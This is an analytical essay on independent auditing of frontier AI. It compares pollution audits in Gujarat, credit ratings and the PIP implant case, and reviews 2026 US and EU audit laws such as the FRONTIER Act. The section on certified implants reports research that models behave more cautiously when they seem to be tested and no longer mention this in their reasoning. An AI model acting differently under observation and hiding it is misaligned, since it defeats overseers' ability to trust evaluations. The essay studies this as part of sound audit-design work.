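### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

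Since 1996, any factory in the Indian state of Gujarat that might pollute heavily has needed a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

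*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

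Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some factories still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors therefore caught at most about one in eight violations. Some 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

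Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit when it wasn't. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors, not from finding better ones.

Average pollution at the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator acted much more harshly on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. The auditors couldn't order a factory to do anything, but their reports mattered because a regulator with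 that power could now believe them.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell which change had the most effect, because they introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomize when the payments started. The new rules also didn't end false reporting. About 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. The two-year experiment may also have been too short for auditors and colleges to start colluding.

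### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI auditing. An auditor that a developer can hire, pay and replace has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had, however skilled its staff are. Expertise alone is therefore not enough to judge whether an auditor deserves authority, because the same firm could deserve trust at one factory and not at another.

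The remedy of a central fund may work less well for AI auditing, because AI evaluators often depend on developers for access rather than money. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it needed Anthropic's permission and will need it again. A central fund would not remove that dependence, though a legal right of access might.

An AI audit is also harder to check than a pollution reading. The colleges could put the same equipment at the same outlet and expect roughly the same number. Two honest teams testing an AI safeguard, however, may report failure rates of 2% and 20% because one is better at attacking it. Paying auditors to match a second team's results could even do harm, because it would encourage them to try the standard attacks that team would also try rather than look for new ones. It would be better to reward an auditor for any real flaw it found and penalize it for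 missing flaws that others found easily.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were available, but few organizations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor may also need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to invest a lot in understanding each client.

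### Credit ratings before 2008

Gujarat's auditors could only report, but credit rating agencies' judgments had binding consequences. A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and many pension funds could buy only those bonds. A top rating of triple-A therefore let issuers sell to funds that could not otherwise have bought from them.

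Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks were combining thousands of mortgages into securities. The bank selling a security paid an agency to rate it, and could ask several agencies for their preliminary views before hiring the most generous. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide and that many borrowers would default together. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

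It is hard to say how much of this was incompetence and how much was a wish to please the banks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than its team handling new business, so the agency could evidently have rated new business more accurately than it did. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

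Giving credit ratings legal force made the problem worse. Investors can learn to ignore a lenient agency if its ratings are only opinions, but if the law treats every triple-A rating alike, a careless rating is as useful to the seller as a careful one. Giving an auditor binding power could likewise make its judgment worse, because the developer would have more to gain from choosing a lenient auditor. The worked example for Raz's test assumed that an auditor would stay as accurate once its decisions became binding, which is reasonable only if the developer doesn't choose the auditor.

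### The certified breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. To sell them in Europe, it needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private organization that a government has authorized to assess medical devices. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved its quality system. PIP then filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body. When French inspectors discovered this in 2010, about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

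TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants themselves or examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved silicone. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test devices, examine business records or make surprise visits, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that it had.

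Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, TÜV Rheinland doesn't seem to have invented its results. It looked at what PIP chose to show it, on days when PIP expected a visit, so it could be honest and skilled and still miss the fraud. An AI auditor could miss a problem in the same way even if the developer committed no fraud. For example, an auditor who tested only Anthropic's public product would not have noticed that the biological weapon filters were off for contractors.

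AI models may also behave differently during an inspection, even if the developer hides nothing. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Newer models no longer mention the user's identity in their written reasoning, as older ones sometimes did, so the effect is harder to detect.

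The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it has no sign that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't reveal problems before they happen. Both seem right, since sampling could show that a safeguard works as well in ordinary use as in tests, but a developer would still need deliberate attacks to find out how it fails.

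### How much an AI audit can rule out

"Audit" can mean anything from a week of testing to years of monitoring, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
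| 2 | Months | Safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments and some of a model's internal workings | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years | All models, training data and major decisions as they happen | Deception that also defeats the auditor's monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

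An auditor at the first level relies mostly on what the company tells it, so it would probably not have caught PIP. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only this level was achievable. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI and wanted the leading developers to reach the second level soon. METR's later eleven-week investigation at Anthropic had some features of the second level, but Anthropic could decline requests for data. The auditor in the biology case, with one week of access, would barely reach the first level.

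Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. These are small sums for a large AI company, so cost is unlikely to be what keeps audits shallow.

Brundage and colleagues also propose rules on independence. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the developer, and people moving between an audit firm and a developer would have to wait before starting work. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may need a higher limit because, with so few developers, they would depend more on each client than accountants usually do. From the third level upward, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. They don't recommend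 a particular payment system, because evidence about the alternatives is scarce.

Several contributors to these proposals work for organizations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These organizations could gain work or influence if audits became standard, which is a reason to be careful with the contributors' claims about how much auditing the world needs. It is less of a reason to doubt their account of what a short audit can miss, since admitting those limits does little to promote audits.

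### Who controls the auditor, and what its tools share with the developer's

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. One scale measures control and payment. A developer that reviews itself gets 0, a second team in the same company gets 1, and an outside firm that the developer hires and pays gets 2. Only an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, and that has an enforceable right of access, gets 3. On this scale, the old audits in Gujarat, the credit ratings and TÜV Rheinland's certificates would all get 2, while the new audits in Gujarat would get 3 or close to it. METR doesn't fit any grade neatly, because it took no money from Anthropic but had no enforceable right of access.

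The other scales measure whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system being audited, and whether the developer could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any scale. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 overall if it used the developer's own model to read the developer's unverified account of itself.

Auditors who share tools may miss the same problems, because auditors increasingly use AI to examine AI and similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the reviewers are worth only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families of models were worth about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two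 independent ones.

The same problem can affect a developer and its auditor. In the worked example for Raz's test, the developer missed 40 of 100 unsafe models and the auditor missed 20. If both had to approve a release, 8 of the 100 would get through with independent errors, and about 18 with errors that had a correlation of 0.5. METR's free use of Anthropic's models during its investigation would be a weakness if those models did much of the checking.

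Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an outside firm relying on the developer's family of models could detect and report as few as 9% of the faults the developer had missed, while an internal team with different tools and tamper-proof records would manage at least 52%. They chose the inputs rather than measuring them, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But the comparison shows that an outside auditor isn't automatically more useful than an inside one.

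### An auditor of auditors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed an audit oversight board for AI, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. The board would monitor auditors and set the standards and scope of their work. It could make rules on whether auditors must rotate between clients and whether they may sell clients other services, and it could discipline auditors who broke the standards. Raji and colleagues also saw benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund.

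Their model was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so an honest audit could have cost Andersen its consulting fees as well as the audit fee. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that accountants the board could inspect produced better audits than those it couldn't. However, Brundage and colleagues note that the board's inspections keep raising concerns about auditors who follow procedures without paying enough attention to detail.

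AI auditing has already had problems of this kind. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled the scope, and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. The September 2026 pledge between AI companies and the White House wouldn't clearly prevent this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who can audit. But the Cato Institute, which prefers loose rules, also says that companies can choose any auditor.

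A board that only certified auditors would do little good, because Gujarat's auditors were certified too. It would need staff who could repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, and such people are as scarce as the auditors.

### Access, staff and time

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. The few with early access rarely got more than a few weeks and often got only days. Some evaluators found that a developer had changed the model partway through their tests, which made earlier results useless. Access has since improved for at least some evaluators. SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR spent time inside Anthropic.

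Staff numbers are a tighter limit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized organizations employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. This seems too strict for testing a single safeguard, where a few good attackers may be enough, but it is more plausible for an audit of a whole company.

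Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless as none. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. But people who share an office become friends, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient toward companies they had inspected before.

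Replacing the auditors regularly would reduce this bias but sacrifice what they had learned, and studies of auditor rotation in accounting have found mixed results. As a compromise, embedded staff could collect the evidence, and colleagues who had never met the developer's employees could interpret it.

Audits also go out of date. OpenAI released a successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in under two months, so an audit lasting several months could easily end after a newer model had replaced the one it examined. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, a three-month-old finding is as outdated as a six-month-old one used to be. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, examine each major release, and monitor the rest automatically. Auditors would state the conditions each finding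 depended on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

### What would make an auditor the better judge

An auditor can lose its advantage over a developer quite easily. The auditor in the worked example caught 80% of unsafe models and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. If it feared losing access and kept quiet about a quarter of the problems it thought it had found, it would stop only 60% of unsafe models, the same as the developer, but would wrongly stop 7.5% of safe ones, compared with the developer's 2%. The developer would then do better to rely on its own judgment.

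An auditor's judgment on a particular question is therefore likely to beat the developer's only if several conditions hold:

- The auditor has done better than the developer in a blind test on that kind of question, such as finding planted flaws, without raising too many false alarms.
- The developer can't choose the auditor, set its pay or cut off its access because of what it finds.
- The auditor can examine the systems the developer actually uses, at times the developer doesn't pick, and can check the developer's statements against other evidence.
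- Someone competent repeats a random sample of the auditor's work, and auditors who are careless or dishonest lose money or their accreditation.
- The finding lapses when the developer makes a change that could affect it.

Probably no AI auditor meets all of these conditions today. A government institute doesn't depend on developers for money, but it may still depend on them for access. Nobody seems to run random checks on AI auditors' work the way the colleges checked auditors in Gujarat.

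The conditions matter most when an auditor reports that it found nothing wrong, because a thorough search is hard to tell from a lazy one, and less when the auditor demonstrates a flaw that the developer can reproduce. In Gujarat, in the credit ratings and in the PIP case, the assessors approved things they should have rejected. This is a reason to trust an auditor's objection more than its approval, at least when the developer chose the auditor. But we can learn little from these cases about how often auditors stop things that would have done no harm.

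## What force audit findings have under current laws and agreements

No law in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026 lets a private auditor order a developer to hold back one of the most capable AI models. But depending on the law, a developer may have to publish an auditor's finding, respond to it or let a regulator see it, and for some products a bad finding can block a sale. The table is ordered from the weakest force to the strongest.

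| What follows from a bad finding | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the developer promised | White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |
| Publication | Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits begin in 2028 |
| A duty to respond | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force for very large online platforms |
| A report to a regulator | FRONTIER Act, regular assessments | Bill before Congress |
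| Referral for an emergency order | FRONTIER Act, imminent risks | Bill before Congress |
| No certificate, so no sale | EU AI Act, notified bodies | Enacted, main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| A direct order | Commerce Department, June 2026 | Used once against Anthropic, with no private auditor giving the order |

### A promise with no deadline

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House accord on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the National Law Review, but companies face no penalty for breaking it and no agency supervises them.

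Trump's phrase has some substance because the companies promised to do more than let auditors in. A committee of independent board members is responsible for making sure the company deals with the problems auditors identify. A company that learned from an audit that a safeguard fails one time in five and did nothing would break its promise. But the accord sets no deadline for fixes, and the company decides what counts as one. The developer in the biology case could therefore launch on schedule, patch the weakness afterward as planned, and still keep its promise.

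The accord is entirely voluntary, and the companies agreed only to be examined. They also don't have to publish the audit reports, so outsiders might never learn of a broken promise.

### Audits that end in publication

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The law requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, update it every year and undergo a yearly independent audit. It also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The audits begin in 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*.

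These are compliance audits, so their findings depend heavily on what the developer's framework promised. If the framework ruled out release whenever a biology safeguard failed more than one time in fifty, an auditor who found a failure rate of one in five could report a breach. The same rate might not be a breach if the framework promised only "appropriate safeguards". Because the audit is yearly, the public may not learn of a weakness until many months after the launch.

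Publishing an audit finding leaves customers, insurers and investors to act on it, but does not require the developer to delay. The finding's value therefore depends on the auditor's expertise and impartiality. The legislature requires the developer to hire an auditor and publish the results, but does not give the auditor's opinion legal force.

The weak force of audit findings is partly deliberate. Illinois and New York took ideas from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast to be sure which rules will work. Acting early might entrench bad policies, but waiting might leave people exposed, so it makes sense to begin with a law that produces evidence. This is a good argument for starting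 with publication, but a weaker one for having no other measures available when the evidence shows that a model is dangerous.

Other states have worked on who may be an auditor. California's AB 1405, enacted in 2026, bars anyone from offering or conducting an AI audit without joining a state registry, and a companion law, SB 813, sets up working groups to write standards for independent verification organizations. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how to license such organizations. These laws don't yet give auditors any power over developers, so a registered auditor in California has no more right to make a developer wait than a hobbyist who finds a flaw at home.

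### A duty to answer

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company can reject an auditor's recommendation but must respond to it. This rule applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not to AI models as such. Each company pays for an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor also recommends specific measures and a timetable for them.

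The company then has one month to adopt a written reply. It must take "due account" of the recommendations. If it doesn't carry one out, it must justify the refusal and describe anything else it did to correct the breach. Regulators receive the audit report and the reply, and the company must publish both within three months of getting the report. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

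Suppose a law like this applied to the biology case and the auditor recommended a delay. The developer could reply that the dangerous answers would help only a trained biologist and that its account monitoring catches most suspicious users. That reply would probably satisfy the law, even if the auditor disagreed with it. Replying that a delay would cost too much might not be enough.

The recommendation therefore only requires the developer to respond. In Raz's terms, it doesn't pre-empt the developer's judgment, because the developer may still act on any reason it is willing to defend in writing. This constrains the developer more than it sounds, since some reasons for launching on schedule would be embarrassing to put in writing. The auditor contributes expertise, and the Commission, which has public authority, decides whether the developer has broken the law.

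### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill, but only the July version has a full public text.

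Under that version, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much like those in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate, not just whether it follows them.

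The bill defines safeguards as "adequate" if they are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it materially contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An IVO would thus have to weigh benefits as well as dangers, as Raz's dependence thesis requires and as most auditors now don't. But the bill doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. Each IVO would propose its own measures in its license application, and would use them if a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, found them adequate.

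Matt Schruers, a tech industry lobbyist, said on December 1 that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure (quoted in Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill leaves most of that definition to the IVOs and the Under Secretary.

A regular assessment would go as follows.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
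| At least every six months | IVO | Report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any recommended fixes |
| 14 days after the developer gets the report | Developer | Tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the fixes |
| Within 7 more days | IVO | Give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 days after the developer gets the report | Developer | Send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish the report with redactions |

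Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that the biology safeguard fails one time in five and recommends that release wait for a tested patch. By March 15 the developer replies that it will patch the weakness after launch. By March 22 the IVO issues an opinion that this isn't enough. By March 31 the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes the report, but it can launch the model on any day in March.

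The bill requires less explanation from the developer than Article 37 does. The developer must describe what it will do about the fixes, but the bill doesn't expressly require reasons for refusing one. However, the auditor can judge the developer's reply, which a European auditor can't do until the next audit.

The timetable also isn't tied to launches, so a developer wouldn't have to wait for a report before releasing anything. An IVO could report more often than every six months if it thought the risks called for it. If an IVO decided between reports that an earlier clean finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer would then have seven days to respond and the IVO seven more to give its opinion, and both documents would reach the Under Secretary within 21 days.

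IVOs would have a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, so unlike today's evaluators, they wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill for access. If a developer redacted too much from the public version of a report, as people might suspect Anthropic did with METR's, federal and state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to read the original and rule on the redaction. The first finding might come more than two years after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers could then wait up to a year after the first suitable IVO got its license before hiring one, and the IVO could take six months to report.

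### What the penalties cover

A very large developer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, or missing a deadline to respond or publish. The same penalty applies to refusing an extra assessment that the Under Secretary requires, and to a serious misstatement in the developer's report to the Under Secretary. Rejecting a recommendation carries no such penalty, so the developer in the March example, which met every deadline and told the truth, would owe nothing.

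A government lawyer could try to argue that the bill requires developers to take corrective action. The developer has to describe the actions that it "has taken or intends to take to implement the corrective actions", which might seem to imply that it will take some. Another provision refers to "corrective action obligations", although no part of the bill says that developers must carry out an IVO's recommendations. But the drafters plainly expected that developers might refuse. Under the license rules, an IVO can keep its license if a model's safeguards prove inadequate because the developer didn't make the fixes the IVO recommended.

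Two other provisions could give some findings more force. A large developer must follow its own safety framework or face the same penalty of $1 million a day, and a court can order it to comply. If the framework sets a limit of one failure in fifty and an auditor finds one in five, the developer would be legally required to delay the launch. But it could loosen the limit just before launch, as long as the framework still met the government's minimum requirements. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days, but the model would already be in use by then.

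The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These rules might make some fixes compulsory for developers, but the phrase appears in a list of rules for overseeing IVOs, so it may cover only the IVOs' own failings. A court would probably require clearer wording before letting an official turn private recommendations into orders.

### Who could suspend a model

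An IVO that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model, and could do so without a referral or despite an IVO's reassurance.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, lasting up to 45 days. Unless there was no time, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. It would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold one and decide. To keep the model suspended after the provisional order ended, the Secretary would need a written finding and a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to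 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would also run the hearing. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could hear a challenge until there was a final order. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn that order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court decided otherwise. So for about six weeks, the Secretary or the chosen officer would be judging the Secretary's own order. The bill presumably allows this because a wrongful suspension of that length does less harm than a pandemic.

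Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, ten times the penalty for denying an IVO access, and anyone who willfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill gives a judge's kind of authority to a public official, while the IVO has a role like a doctor's, with a duty to call the official in an emergency. This division also avoids most private nondelegation problems.

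The biology case would probably never reach the Secretary. An imminent catastrophic risk must be "present or impending", and even the auditor's higher estimate was one successful misuse every 112 years. A lawyer could argue that a standing weakness is a present risk, but if that were enough, nearly every serious flaw would be an emergency. More likely, the finding would follow the ordinary timetable and the developer could overrule it. Fathom wanted the government to have more power in cases like this, where a flaw is serious but a catastrophe isn't near.

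### Immunity and lost licenses

If an IVO approved a model that later caused a catastrophe, nearly all the victims would be unable to sue the IVO. If it had a license when it assessed the model, they could sue only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules couldn't be found to have committed willful misconduct. People who lost only property couldn't sue even if the misconduct was deliberate. The bill gives developers no such immunity, whereas under Ball's proposal, approval would protect them from lawsuits.

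This immunity makes sense because a firm that charges a few million dollars for an assessment couldn't survive a claim for the cost of a pandemic, and few firms would take the work if they risked one. Immunity is also easier to accept for someone who only advises. If an IVO could block releases on its own, the same immunity would seem to excuse it from the responsibility that Adams thinks a commander must accept.

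With most lawsuits ruled out, the threat of losing its license has to keep an IVO careful. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the IVO had described its methods misleadingly, departed seriously from them, lost its independence from the AI industry, broken its other duties or fallen behind the technology. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer hadn't made the recommended fix.

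This exception gives an IVO a reason to be cautious. If it is unsure about a safeguard, it can protect its license by recommending a fix, and the developer will bear the cost if the fix was unnecessary. But the developer would choose its IVO, which also gives the IVO a reason to be lenient, as Scholl worries. For rare disasters, the incentive to be lenient is probably stronger, since an annoyed client can leave at once.

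### The bill's prospects

The bill's July version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets, so the bill might have replaced Illinois's audits with similar federal ones. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

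*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rewrite would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which may help her, but any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. On the December panel, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how much any law would cover.

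### Certificates that a product needs

Europe already lets private bodies keep some products off the market. Under the EU's AI Act, certain high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, as TÜV Rheinland was in the breast implant case. The notified body can refuse the certificate. If a certified system later stops meeting the Act's requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the company corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons for its decisions, and the company can appeal them.

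A notified body's decision is fully binding. A company can't legally sell its system without the body's certificate, even if it correctly believes the system is safe. The decision is binding because a government designated the body, so the company could ignore the same conclusion from a laboratory without that designation.

Some rules respond to problems that weakened earlier private gatekeepers. A company can choose its notified body, but it must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one, and a notified body that refuses to approve a company's quality system must tell the others. Banks seeking triple-A ratings in 2006 faced no such restrictions. If a notified body isn't satisfied with the company's own tests, it must run adequate tests itself, which goes beyond the general duties that the European Court of Justice found in the PIP case. But a notified body's approval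 also gives access to the market, so a careless one can do more harm than an auditor with only a veto.

Very few AI systems would need one of these certificates, mainly biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers don't fully follow official technical standards, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants, assess their own systems. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems such as biometrics and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law journal article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

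The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models don't need a certificate from a notified body, but the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. For the models that worry people most, Europe has chosen to have outside experts report and a public body decide, much as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did.

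### Orders from the government

The strongest action against a leading model in 2026 came from the Commerce Department, not an auditor. On June 12 the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. A June executive order had called for a voluntary system giving the government early access to top models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

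The Commerce Department's authority came from its public role. Export control law doesn't require it to get a finding from an independent evaluator, and exempts most of its decisions from ordinary court review. The department may have had good evidence and made a good decision. But without seeing the standard or the reasons, neither a developer nor the public can tell whether the developer does better by deferring to an official. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework.

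The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of action in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. An export control order that rested substantially on it would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The bill's limit wouldn't apply if the government gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, so an official determined to restrict a model would have a motive to find one.

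Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes broader government power, including the power to block risky training. It also calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei runs a company that would be subject to these rules and might find them easier to follow than smaller rivals would, so the suspicion is fair, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad.

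The outside evaluators would still only test and report, and the government would hold the power to block. Unlike the Secretary's emergency orders, the waiting period would not require anyone to show that a catastrophe was near, because it would apply to every developer that reached the same point. Its best justification is the argument for a common judge, since each company can wait without losing ground to its rivals if they have to wait too.

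However, someone would have to decide when a model was "much stronger". METR and Anthropic nearly agreed on how fast Anthropic was progressing but still disagreed about whether Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. If the law defined the measure precisely and named an outside evaluator to take it, the evaluator's score would start the 60 or 90 days. The developer would then have to wait because of an audit finding, even though the evaluator had not ordered it to.

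## When an audit finding should bind

Two kinds of power could make an audit finding binding. An auditor with full control could either block a model's release or force the developer to go ahead with it, while an auditor with a veto could only block it. The earlier arguments about consent favor a veto because an audit firm can't accept a danger on the public's behalf, and the error rates also favor one.

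### A veto does better than full control

In the worked example for Raz's test, one model in ten is unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model is 50 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe one. The expected loss per model is 2.02 if the developer decides and 1.09 if the auditor decides.

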